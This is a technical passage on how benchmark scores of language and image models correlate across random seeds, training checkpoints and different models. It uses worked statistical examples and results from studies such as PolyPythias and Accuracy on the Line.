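Two of the 50 runs in PolyPythias clearly failed. For each model size and test, Van der Wal and colleagues compared the final scores of the ten seeds and looked for networks more than two standard deviations from the average. Only seeds 3 and 4 at 410M weights met this criterion. Both runs had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error, and their test performance dropped sharply.

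A failed run does badly on every test, so it raises every correlation between tests. Suppose ten runs with different seeds take several tests, their scores on different tests are unrelated, and each test has a standard deviation of 1 point. If one run then fails and scores 10 points lower on every test, the formula for groups gives an increase of 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 9 in the variance of each test and the covariance of every pair. Every correlation rises from 0 to 9/10, or 0.9. A factor analysis would show a very strong general factor, even though scores on different tests are unrelated among the other nine runs. Even with 100 runs and one failure, the correlations would be about 0.5.

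PolyPythias shows the effect in real networks. Van der Wal and colleagues do not give the correlations between tests, but the average correlation can be calculated from one of their statistics. They took the four tests on which models of every size beat chance: ARC Easy, a second science quiz (SciQ), a test of practical common sense (PIQA) and a test of predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). They averaged each network's four standardised scores and reported the variance of this average across the ten seeds. This variance equals 0.25 + 0.75 × the average correlation between tests, so it would be 1 if the four scores were perfectly correlated and 0.25 if they were uncorrelated. It is also the share of the four scores' total variance that their average captures, so the first principal component must explain at least as much.

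| Number of weights | Variance of the four-test average | Implied average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 31M | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 70M | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 160M | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 410M | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The near-perfect correlation at 410M is what two failed runs would produce, and it says almost nothing about the eight healthy ones.

The other four sizes had no outliers by the same rule. In these sizes, seeds that do well on one of the tests tend to do well on the others. A single average captures between 58% and 84% of the variance, about as much as the general factor does in studies of different models. If the tests were unrelated, it would capture about 25%, give or take 10 percentage points by chance.

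By contrast, scores on the stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues gave their BERT classifiers correlated only 0.11 on average across seeds. Those classifiers were nearly equal in ordinary accuracy and the tests probed unusual weaknesses, whereas the four tests here measure ordinary performance. Uneven losses late in training could also explain the correlations here. Van der Wal and colleagues found that all sizes except 410M lost accuracy on some tests late in training, and the smallest lost the most. If some seeds lost more than others, their scores on every test would fall together, as in a mild version of a failed run. The implied correlations also rest on only four tests and ten seeds per size, so differences between the sizes mean little.

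One precaution is to correlate ranks instead of scores. In the invented example, the failed run would then count only as the last of ten, and the expected correlation would drop from 0.9 to about 0.27. Removing failed runs is also reasonable when the question is how abilities relate in a working network. The researcher should base the removal rule on training loss and fix it before seeing any test scores, because dropping seeds that score badly would remove some of the variation the study is meant to explain.

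### How much a seed changes the score

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the starting weights or data order can move the benchmark accuracy of 1.3B-parameter models by 2 to 4 points. By this account, many published improvements of 2 points are due to luck. Another recent estimate of the size of seed effects seems to conflict with this one.

The smaller estimate comes from a study of whether language models learn faster after a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3B weights three times without the warm-up, changing the starting weights and the data order each time. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

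| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 55.9 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 0.2 |
| Practical common sense (PIQA) | 69.8 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 48.5 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 0.7 |
| Science facts (OpenBookQA) | 32.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 1.0 |
| Grammar, all topics (BLiMP) | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 0.8 |
| Grammar, quantifiers such as "at least" | 77.8 | 72.4 | 79.3 | 3.6 |
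| Grammar, words such as "ever" | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 4.5 |

Part of the conflict comes from different ways of describing the spread. The gap between the best and worst of eight runs is, on average, 2.85 times the standard deviation. If Allen-Zhu's swings of 2 to 4 points are best-to-worst gaps, they correspond to a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.4 points, which overlaps with the figures for single tests in the table.

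Yamaguchi and colleagues also averaged each score over six checkpoints from the second half of training, which removes some of the variation in scores from a single final checkpoint. On the grammar test, the warm-up's effect on the score had a different direction in six of 12 comparisons when measured with this average instead of the final checkpoint alone.

The effect of the seed depends most on the choice of test, and it can be large for a narrow ability even when it barely changes an overall score. The ten-test average differs by at most half a point, but accuracy on one grammar topic differs by 8 points among the same three networks.

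Across the three networks, the overall average had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. That figure would have been 0.20 if the ten tests had been unrelated and 0.57 if they had moved together perfectly. This suggests there is no general factor across these seeds, unlike in the small PolyPythias networks. But three networks are very weak evidence, and some of the spread in each score is luck on particular questions, which would hide a factor.

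Even a modest change to the training recipe can affect scores more than the seed does. The warm-up raised scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, by 3.2 points on average, while the seeds differed by only 0.3 points.

### Small models and the cost of seeds

Most public suites stop at 1B parameters or fewer, and models that small can't do many of the tasks researchers want to correlate. Models of every size did no better than guessing on four of the eight tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, including a harder set of science questions and a test of logical reasoning. A factor analysis of PolyPythias has to leave those tests out, so it can't show how reasoning correlates with other abilities. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia models below 1B parameters did badly at simple addition and multiplication even with 16 worked examples in the prompt.

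Somewhat larger networks have the same problem. Allen-Zhu gave 1.3B-parameter models the birth years of three people, then told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models could only guess the second group's birth years. A study of how reasoning correlates with knowledge would have no reasoning to measure at this scale.

Larger networks would solve this, but Biderman and colleagues judged it "ruinously expensive" to train Pythia with many seeds. They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million and chose to train one copy of each model. Training all eight sizes once used 136,070 hours of A100 GPU time. If the estimate covers one run of every size per seed, it implies a price of about $2.90 per GPU-hour, from which the cost of each size can be calculated.

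| Number of weights | GPU-hours per run | Cost of 25 seeds | Cost of 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 510 | $40,000 | $150,000 |
| 410M | 2,540 | $190,000 | $750,000 |
| 1B | 4,830 | $350,000 | $1.4 million |
| 2.8B | 14,240 | $1.0 million | $4.2 million |
| 6.9B | 33,500 | $2.5 million | $9.8 million |
| 12B | 72,300 | $5.3 million | $21 million |

The last column matters because precision improves slowly: halving the standard error of a correlation takes four times as many seeds.

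Shorter training is one way to save money. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained their 3B model on 21 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Pythia used 300 billion. Each run took about 1,136 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what Pythia's 2.8B model took. At the same price per GPU-hour, 100 such runs would cost about $330,000. The models would be less capable than fully trained ones of the same size, and differences between seeds might reflect how quickly the models learn instead of what they finally learn.

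## Checkpoint series as a population

A laboratory that can't afford a hundred training runs can instead save a hundred checkpoints from one run. Each row of the score table is then a different checkpoint of the same network. A PolyPythias run has 154 checkpoints, while the suite has only ten seeds per model size. But almost every score rises during training, and that alone nearly guarantees a general factor.

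### A general factor from growth alone

The scores below are invented percentages of correct answers for one network at five evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Arithmetic | Reading | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 39 | 12 |
| 2 | 29 | 47 | 14 |
| 3 | 38 | 50 | 18 |
| 4 | 49 | 53 | 24 |
| 5 | 62 | 61 | 32 |

Arithmetic correlates 0.97 with reading and 0.99 with coding, and reading correlates 0.95 with coding. The first principal component accounts for 98% of the variance. But arithmetic and reading have nothing in common here except that both improve. Each score rises along a straight line, by 10 points per checkpoint for arithmetic and 5 for the other two, with deviations of a point or two. The deviations in arithmetic are unrelated to those in reading.

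In the one-factor model, the factor here is the amount of training, and each test's loading is its correlation with the checkpoint number. The loadings are 0.99 for arithmetic and 0.98 for reading, and their product equals the observed correlation of 0.97 between the two tests.

Real networks can have loadings nearly as high. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) measured how well Pythia models separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14M weights, the logarithm of the training step explained about 85% of the variation in this skill across checkpoints, which corresponds to a loading of 0.92. A second skill that depended on training to the same degree would correlate 0.85 with it, even if the two had no other connection.

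*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,612 checkpoints and ten benchmarks. It gives each checkpoint a single ability estimate, which rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. An estimate from one benchmark also predicted scores on other benchmarks that measure the same ability. This is useful for forecasting, but the general rise in scores during training would account for much of this predictive power.

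Abilities can correlate even if they improve at different speeds. The technical report on *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search tasks, covers 54 checkpoints from one pretraining run, between 0.04 trillion and 4.19 trillion tokens. Every benchmark improved from the first checkpoints to the last, but at diverging rates. In the invented table, reading improves half as fast as arithmetic and still correlates 0.97 with it, because correlation doesn't depend on the slope of a line. The correlation would weaken only if the curves had different shapes, for example if one score levelled off while another kept climbing. The report describes "increasingly uneven marginal returns", which suggests that the shapes did differ. The next stage of training therefore used data aimed at particular capabilities.

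A factor of this kind is real in that more training does improve most abilities. But it isn't evidence that the abilities depend on one another. A child's height and vocabulary also correlate strongly over time, because both increase with age.

### Taking out the growth

A simple way to remove the trend is to fit a straight line to each test's scores and correlate the departures from those lines. Another is to correlate the changes in score from one checkpoint to the next. The table gives both results for the invented scores.

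| Pair of tests | Raw scores | Departures from a line | Changes between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and reading | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading and coding | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic and coding | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods correctly find no link between reading and the other two tests. The perfect correlation between arithmetic and coding is an artifact of growth during training. Both scores rise faster as training goes on, and removing a straight-line trend leaves the same bend in both columns. Learning curves usually bend, since most skills start near chance, improve quickly and then level off. Using the logarithm of the training step helps only if the curve is straight on that scale.

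Another weakness of correlating changes is that subtracting two noisy scores adds their noise variances. Suppose real gains between consecutive checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance of the change is then 0.09 from real gains and 2 from noise, so its reliability is about 4%. Two such abilities with perfectly correlated real gains would appear to correlate at about 0.04. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart increases the gains without increasing the noise, but leaves fewer changes to correlate.

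A suite with several seeds allows a better correction. At each checkpoint, the researcher can subtract the seeds' average score from each seed's score, which removes the common learning curve whatever its shape. The remaining correlations show whether a seed that is ahead of the others in arithmetic at that checkpoint also tends to be ahead in reading. The ten seeds of PolyPythias give nine independent deviations from the average at every checkpoint.

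Release dates cause a milder version of the problem in studies of finished models, as Krakauer found. Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?*. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date accounted for half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the date trend, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to about 60%.

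According to Zhu, this correction is meant to show what the benchmarks measure beyond release date, not to remove time as noise, because later models contain real progress. The same holds for checkpoints, but training step explains far more of the variation among checkpoints than release date does among models, so much less may be left to analyse.

### Why 154 checkpoints are worth about four

Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network. If a score is above its trend at step 50,000, it will probably still be above it at step 51,000, so the second measurement adds little. Statisticians describe this with the lag-one autocorrelation *r*, the correlation between each value in a series and the next. When the correlation fades steadily with distance, *n* values give about as much information about an average as

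*n* × (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

independent ones. For 154 checkpoints with an autocorrelation of 0.95, this is 154 × 0.05 / 1.95, or about 4.

Saving the network more often would not add information, because the amount of information depends on how long the run lasts compared with how long a departure from the trend persists. With twice as many checkpoints, the autocorrelation between neighbours would rise to about 0.975, and the formula would still give 4.

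The formula gives a slightly larger effective sample size for a correlation between two tests, because the product of their autocorrelations replaces *r*. If both autocorrelations are 0.95, the 154 checkpoints are equivalent to about 8 independent ones. A correlation near zero would then have a standard error of roughly 0.35, compared with 0.08 for 154 unrelated networks. An analyst who ignored this would mistake many chance correlations for real ones and keep too many factors, as with the near-copies on public leaderboards.

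These figures assume evenly spaced checkpoints, but the PolyPythias checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Eleven come before step 1,000 and 143 from step 1,000 onwards, so late training dominates any factor analysis that uses them all. Only ten cover steps 1,000 to 10,000, when much of the learning takes place. Choosing checkpoints evenly on a logarithmic scale would give that period more weight and could produce a different factor from the same run.

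### Phases of training

Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on their multiple-choice tests starts to improve at about step 1,000, when the networks have read about two billion tokens. Other researchers had seen Pythia models develop induction heads at around the same point in training. These are parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

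Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to measure how easily features such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment could be read from the networks' internal responses. The classifiers improved rapidly between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, then mostly stayed level. Their learning curves correlated 0.99 on average between network sizes, partly because any two curves that start low and end high will correlate strongly.

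Some scores fall during training. Van der Wal and colleagues report that smaller networks lose accuracy between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and connect this to earlier findings that the internal representations of small networks have too few dimensions for the vocabulary they must predict. If several scores fall together, subtracting a linear trend from each will not remove the shared fall, and the residuals will correlate. The resulting factor would reflect a weakness of small networks more than a general ability.

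Between about steps 100 and 1,000, the networks began to learn gender agreement, a rule of grammar, and suddenly developed a strong preference for words that refer to men. Across these checkpoints, a useful skill and a bias would therefore load on the same factor. The timing suggests a possible reason for the preference, since networks at this stage mostly predict words by how common they are, and words for men are more common in much written text. The timing does not show that the grammatical rule depends on the bias. Scores on a second test of gender bias, which covers more varied stereotypes, rose less sharply.

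The similarity between seeds also rises and falls during training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word probabilities of five seeds at each PolyPythias size, and found that it changed in four phases.

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | How the networks predict |
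|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | hardly changes | all words are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | by overall word frequency |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | starting to use the context |
| After 2,000 | slowly rises, at least in larger networks | using more of the context |

In the third phase, every seed predicted the text better than before, but the seeds' predictions diverged because each began to use context in its own way. The smallest networks differed from one another about as much at the end of training as at the start. Seeds continued to differ most in their predictions of rare words and of nouns, verbs and adjectives, while their predictions of words such as "the" and "of" soon became much the same. The pattern on a grammar test was broadly similar.

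The choice of checkpoint matters a great deal in a study across seeds. At step 256, networks with different seeds are nearly identical, so their scores have little real variance to correlate. By step 2,000, the scores have much more. The networks' agreement on multiple-choice answers peaks at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settles near 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the peak is an artefact of all the networks giving the same wrong answers before they have learned anything useful.

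Some of this shared timing may come from the training recipe. The PolyPythias runs raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, until about step 2,000 and then slowly lower it. The third phase ends at that same point, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the early rise in the learning rate may affect their results. The jumps that Rivière and Trott found at steps 1,000 and 2,000 may have happened earlier, because Pythia has no saved checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000.

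Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases in the weights, using a statistical model to sort the checkpoints of each model size into five states based on summary figures such as the overall magnitude of the weights. Healthy runs passed through the states in one direction and changed state at similar steps. The two failed runs at 410M went back to earlier states, and they left the normal path long before their scores fell. But the states predicted the final score reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

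### Whether abilities arrive in a fixed order

If networks always learn the same things in the same order, a new seed follows roughly the same path. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) tested this with four copies of a small GPT-2 that differed in their starting weights. At each step, it measured the correlation between two copies' scores across a range of grammatical phenomena. The correlation was zero before training. By step 10,000, when the networks were still poor at predicting text, it was high, and it stayed high.

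*Language acquisition* (2023) used far more seeds, training variants of GPT-2 from 48 of them and giving the networks 96 tests of grammar and other linguistic skills every 100 steps. All the networks ended up above chance on 64 tests, and the order in which they learned these correlated 0.743 across networks. The order is clearly not random, but with a correlation of this size, individual networks could still often learn neighbouring skills in a different order.

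Broader stages of language learning also seem to follow a sequence. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) examined checkpoints of two open models, Pythia and OLMo 3. Both learned word forms and sentence structure before their representations of meaning became stable.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with word counts from their training text. The checkpoints came from networks with between 14M and 12B weights. As training progressed, the predictions were closest to the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of three-word sequences, and so on up to five words. The order was the same in Pythia, in Stanford's copies of GPT-2, and in 18 new networks that Michaelov and colleagues trained, using six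 seeds for each of three architectures. Two of those architectures, Mamba and RWKV, are not transformers. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 networks correlated at 0.93 or more, across architectures as well as seeds.

This seems to conflict with the sharp divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found because the two teams measured different things. A correlation measures whether two networks assign high and low probabilities to the same words. Fehlauer and colleagues note that two networks that both base their predictions on word frequency would correlate almost perfectly even if one were far more confident than the other. Networks can go through the same sequence of stages and still differ in the details that determine which questions they get right.

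The internal structure of networks seems to develop similarly too, though this evidence is thinner. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a tiny network with 3M weights, two layers and 16 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. For many words in context, they measured how sensitive the network's prediction of the word was to small changes in each head. On a two-dimensional map of these measurements, groups of words separated during training, including the repeated phrases that induction heads handle. The maps for three other seeds looked very similar. The comparison was visual rather than statistical, and the mapping method can distort distances.

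One component explained 99% of the variance in these sensitivities early in training and 95% at the end. This component separates words that most heads help to predict from words that most heads suppress. It is not a general factor and has no bearing on whether abilities correlate across test takers, because the table's rows are words in context and its columns are attention heads, all from a single network at one checkpoint.

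Rivière and Trott looked for the attention heads behind a network's skill at separating word meanings. In the 14M network, two heads in the third layer began to attend to the helpful word ("marinated") at about the time this skill improved. Rivière and Trott reproduced this developmental analysis with the network's other seeds. When a head and a skill develop together, that is weak evidence that one causes the other, just as it is for two skills. They therefore disabled the heads, and performance fell, especially in the 14M network. Researchers could similarly test whether arithmetic depends on reading by damaging a network's reading ability and measuring its arithmetic.

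These studies are fairly strong evidence that networks learn word statistics and grammar in much the same order whatever the seed. They hardly cover mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which most networks trained with many seeds cannot handle.

A fixed order is also compatible with any number of factors. The model that Truong and colleagues use comes from item response theory, a method for analysing exams. The chance that a checkpoint answers a question correctly is

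σ(*d* × (θ − *z*))

where θ is the checkpoint's ability, *z* is the difficulty of the question, *d* is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. As θ rises during training, the network passes that point first on the easy questions and later on the hard ones. A single ability can therefore produce a long sequence of skills that arrive one after another. So can many separate abilities that each take a different amount of training.

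The order can even create extra factors that mean nothing. Suppose each skill is absent until some point in the run and complete after it. If one skill arrives after a fraction *a* of the checkpoints and another after a later fraction *b*, their scores correlate at

√( *a*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *a*)) )

A skill that appears after 40% of the checkpoints and one that appears after 60% correlate at 0.67, but the correlation is only 0.11 if they appear after 10% and 90%. With enough tests, a factor analysis would group the skills by when they appear. An analyst might name the groups "grammar" and "reasoning" even if one ability drove every skill and the questions differed only in difficulty.

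The order in which abilities are learned does not affect how they correlate across seeds. If grammar always comes before reasoning, then grammar has a higher average score than reasoning at most checkpoints, but correlations do not depend on averages. They depend on whether a seed that learns grammar earlier than the other seeds also learns reasoning earlier. If so, seeds would differ in pace, and scores from the middle of training would show a general factor that might fade once the slower seeds caught up. None of the studies of learning order reports the correlation between these learning times.

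### Whether checkpoints resemble finished models

A half-trained large network might have the same mix of abilities as a finished small one. If so, checkpoints could be used in place of the different models that most studies use. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, come closest to testing this. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families (sets of similar models of different sizes) on a range of common benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9).

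The 77 models that Ruan and colleagues studied are all finished, with no intermediate checkpoints. Within a family such as Pythia, every model trains on the same amount of text, so compute increases only with the size of the network, whereas across the checkpoints of one run it increases only with the amount of text. Ruan and colleagues estimate compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. This treats the two kinds of increase as interchangeable, but nobody has shown that they are interchangeable in their effect on abilities.

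Truong and colleagues found the same straight-line relation between their checkpoints' ability and the logarithm of compute. But in the small PolyPythias networks, accuracy on some tests falls as compute continues to rise.

The scores that Ruan and colleagues collected also show that larger models don't always do better on every test. The table compares HellaSwag with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common false beliefs. For each of two model families, it gives the scores of the smallest and largest models and the correlation between the two tests across seven sizes, calculated from the same data.

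| Family | HellaSwag, smallest to largest | TruthfulQA, smallest to largest | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B weights | 27% to 70% | 48% to 33% | −0.99 |
| Qwen1.5, 0.5B to 72B weights | 49% to 86% | 38% to 60% | 0.96 |

In both families one factor, size, accounts for nearly all the variation in these two tests. But in Pythia it has a negative loading on TruthfulQA, so it isn't a general factor. The change of sign could be due to the families' different training data or their different ranges of size. Loadings could also change sign across checkpoints, so a factor found in one run may not carry over to a run with another recipe.

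The existing Pythia models would allow a direct test of whether checkpoints and finished models share one space of abilities. After a twelfth of its training, at about step 12,000, the model with 12B weights has used as much compute as the finished 1B model. If the space is shared, these two networks should have similar scores on every benchmark. A broader test would calculate the components from finished models only, then measure how much of the variation among checkpoints those components leave unexplained. If that share were much more than the 3% that three components leave unexplained among finished models, partly trained networks would have mixes of abilities that no finished model in the sample has.

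## Accuracy inside and outside the training distribution

Researchers have studied how a network's in-distribution accuracy correlates with its out-of-distribution accuracy in several kinds of population. Across different models, the two often rise together so regularly that one nearly determines the other. Across seeds and late checkpoints of a single recipe, the correlation can disappear or become negative. Researchers can't tell how many underlying factors there are from the single correlation between two scores, but they can use it to check whether a link found in one population holds in another.

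### Straight lines across thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy. The models ranged from large neural networks to simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image.

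They first put every accuracy through the probit transform, which replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Like Kearns's change of scale, this stretches the differences between scores near 0% and 100%. After the transform, many of the plots were close to a straight line:

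probit(out-of-distribution accuracy) = *a* × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + *b*

If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0, models that score 80%, 95% and 99% in-distribution score about 72%, 88% and 95% out-of-distribution. The raw scores follow a curve, where a rise from 95% to 99% in-distribution corresponds to a rise of about 7 points out-of-distribution.

The table gives R², the share of the variance that the line accounts for, for some of the experiments. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories.

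| Training data | Out-of-distribution test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | new photographs, collected in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs from another source | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | test photographs with added fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | later years, accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 0.536 |
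| CIFAR-10 | test photographs with random noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides | slides from a new hospital | 0.40 |

In the first few rows, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy correlate above 0.99, so they measure almost the same thing. *CNS-Bench* (2025) similarly reports that larger image classifiers do better on altered images because their in-distribution accuracy is higher. Within one family of networks, size correlated −0.36 with out-of-distribution accuracy after controlling for in-distribution accuracy.

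Miller and colleagues also tested checkpoints of CIFAR-10 networks after each of 350 passes through the training data, and the results fell on the same line as the finished models (R² = 0.99). Improvement during training would make the two scores correlate anyway, but it would not put them on that line. Changing a model's size or training settings, or cutting the training set to a few thousand images, also moved models along the line. When the scatter is this small, the slope is close to the ratio of the two tests' unstandardised loadings, so a shared slope is better evidence of a shared structure than a similar correlation.

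When different models are plotted by their accuracy inside and outside the training distribution, the points can fall on a straight line even if the two accuracies correlate only weakly across seeds, because seeds differ too little to affect the line. Across D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet seeds, ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on corrupted photographs.

### A theory of the lines

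Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case in which such a line must appear. Each image is a point in a space with *d* dimensions. The points of one class scatter around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, both with spread σ. A linear classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary, and θ is the direction at right angles to it. The shift multiplies μ by α, pushes it a distance β in a random direction Δ and multiplies the spread by γ. For any such classifier,

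probit(out-of-distribution accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ)

The last term contains the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this cosine is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.003 when *d* is 100,000. The term is therefore close to zero, and every classifier lies near a line with slope α/γ. A different seed or training method changes θ, which moves the classifier mostly along this line.

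The argument requires that Δ have no connection with θ. It fails if someone chooses the shift to harm a particular network, as D'Amour and colleagues did in their theoretical example. It can also fail if pretraining data contain information about the shift, which is one possible reason pretrained networks follow a different line on the wildlife photographs.

The spread must also keep the same shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. Noise of equal strength in every direction gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the photographs gave 0.93. The theory predicts at least one of the exceptions, though real images and networks are much more complicated than those it describes.

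### Tissue slides from a new hospital

The largest exception is Camelyon17, a dataset in which the network has to decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals, and the out-of-distribution test uses a fourth, which stains and photographs its slides differently. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the fourth hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

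Training randomness doesn't explain all of this scatter. Miller and colleagues trained each model with ten seeds and averaged the results, which should remove nine tenths of the variance that comes from seeds. R² stayed about the same, at 0.39, so different types of network deviate from any common line even after averaging over seeds.

Stopping training earlier made much more difference. When Miller and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out data from the three training hospitals, R² rose to 0.77. They did not establish why, but the result suggests that much of the scatter arises late in training.

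The test set may also be less informative than 85,054 independent patches would be, because its patches come from only ten slides at one hospital. A network that handles the staining on one slide poorly can misclassify thousands of patches together. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by building a test set from many altered copies of a few photographs. Out-of-distribution accuracy then varied much more between models.

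### Ten pretraining seeds and ten epochs

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used Camelyon17 to compare populations of models trained with one recipe. They started from ten networks of the same design that the dataset's creators had trained on it with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, starting from random weights, with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which produced 1,000 classifiers.

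Networks with different pretraining seeds had similar in-distribution accuracy but quite different accuracy at the new hospital. Changing the retraining seed had little effect. More epochs raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy for nearly all ten pretrained networks. The evidence comes from plots, and for some networks the trend is visible only on a magnified scale. Still, the ten networks are separate repetitions, which matters more than having 1,000 classifiers derived from them.

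When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten pretraining seeds together and kept only the classifiers retrained for ten epochs, the inverse relation disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with almost no variation in in-distribution accuracy and a great deal in out-of-distribution accuracy.

The table sets these results beside the ones from different models.

| Population | Out-of-distribution test | Relation between the two accuracies |
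|---|---|---|
| Different models | new photographs like CIFAR-10 | steep rising line |
| Checkpoints of one training run | new photographs like CIFAR-10 | the same rising line |
| Different models | new hospital | loose, R² = 0.40 |
| Pretraining seeds, equal training | new hospital | vertical line |
| Retraining length, one pretraining seed | new hospital | falling |

The two rows about training length differ in the networks' starting points as well as the data. The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, so their plots show accuracy rising from near chance. Teney and colleagues' classifiers started with features that already suited the task, so their plots cover only the last part of that rise. A slight fall in accuracy late in training would be hard to see in the CIFAR-10 plots because they cover a much wider range.

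### Whether earlier studies chose too narrow a population

Several large studies reported no inverse relations between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution. Teney and colleagues argue that the way these studies sampled models would have hidden such relations. Most compared many architectures, but networks with different architectures often learn similar rules and fail in similar ways. Many trained every model for the same number of epochs or discarded models with lower in-distribution accuracy, which leaves only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy to compare.

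Pooling several pretraining seeds hides the relation further, much as pooling recipes hides a correlation among seeds. Suppose that, across the epochs of one network, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points in-distribution and 2 points out-of-distribution, and the two accuracies correlate at −0.9. If the seeds' mean accuracies also have a standard deviation of 8 points out-of-distribution but are identical in-distribution, the correlation in the pooled data is only −0.22.

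To get a more varied population, Teney and colleagues also trained 24 last layers at a time, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. The resulting classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. For some pretrained networks, out-of-distribution accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

This method also has a selection problem. Teney and colleagues chose its settings because they gave a wide range of in-distribution accuracies, and few developers would train a network this way. The varied classifiers show which combinations of scores a network can have. The inverse trend among the ordinary classifiers is much fainter, but it is better evidence of how abilities correlate in practice because ordinary training shows which combinations are common.

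They then retrained models on five more datasets with ten seeds per method and plotted every epoch. Accuracy inside and outside the training distribution was inversely related to some extent in four of the five. The inverse relation was clear for classifying abstracts of scientific preprints from a later period, and for a set of bird pictures whose test images reverse the usual link between bird and background. It was slight for yearbook portraits from other decades, and the relation was mostly positive for hospital readmission records.

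### How the size of the shift changes the sign

Teney and colleagues give a minimal linear model in which the trade-off appears. A network predicts a number *y* from two kinds of feature. An invariant feature has the same relation to *y* everywhere. A spurious feature equals *y* plus noise, and the amount of noise depends on where the data come from. They prove that adding a spurious feature always lowers in-distribution error, but raises out-of-distribution error if the noise changes enough.

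The following invented example has one feature of each kind. The invariant feature predicts *y* with an error variance of 1. The variance of the noise in the spurious feature is 0.25 in the training data, 0.5 after a mild shift and 4 after a severe one. A network gives weight *w* to the spurious feature and 1 − *w* to the invariant one, so its average squared error is

(1 − *w*)² × 1 + *w*² × (noise variance)

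| Weight on the spurious feature | In-distribution error | Error after a mild shift | Error after a severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
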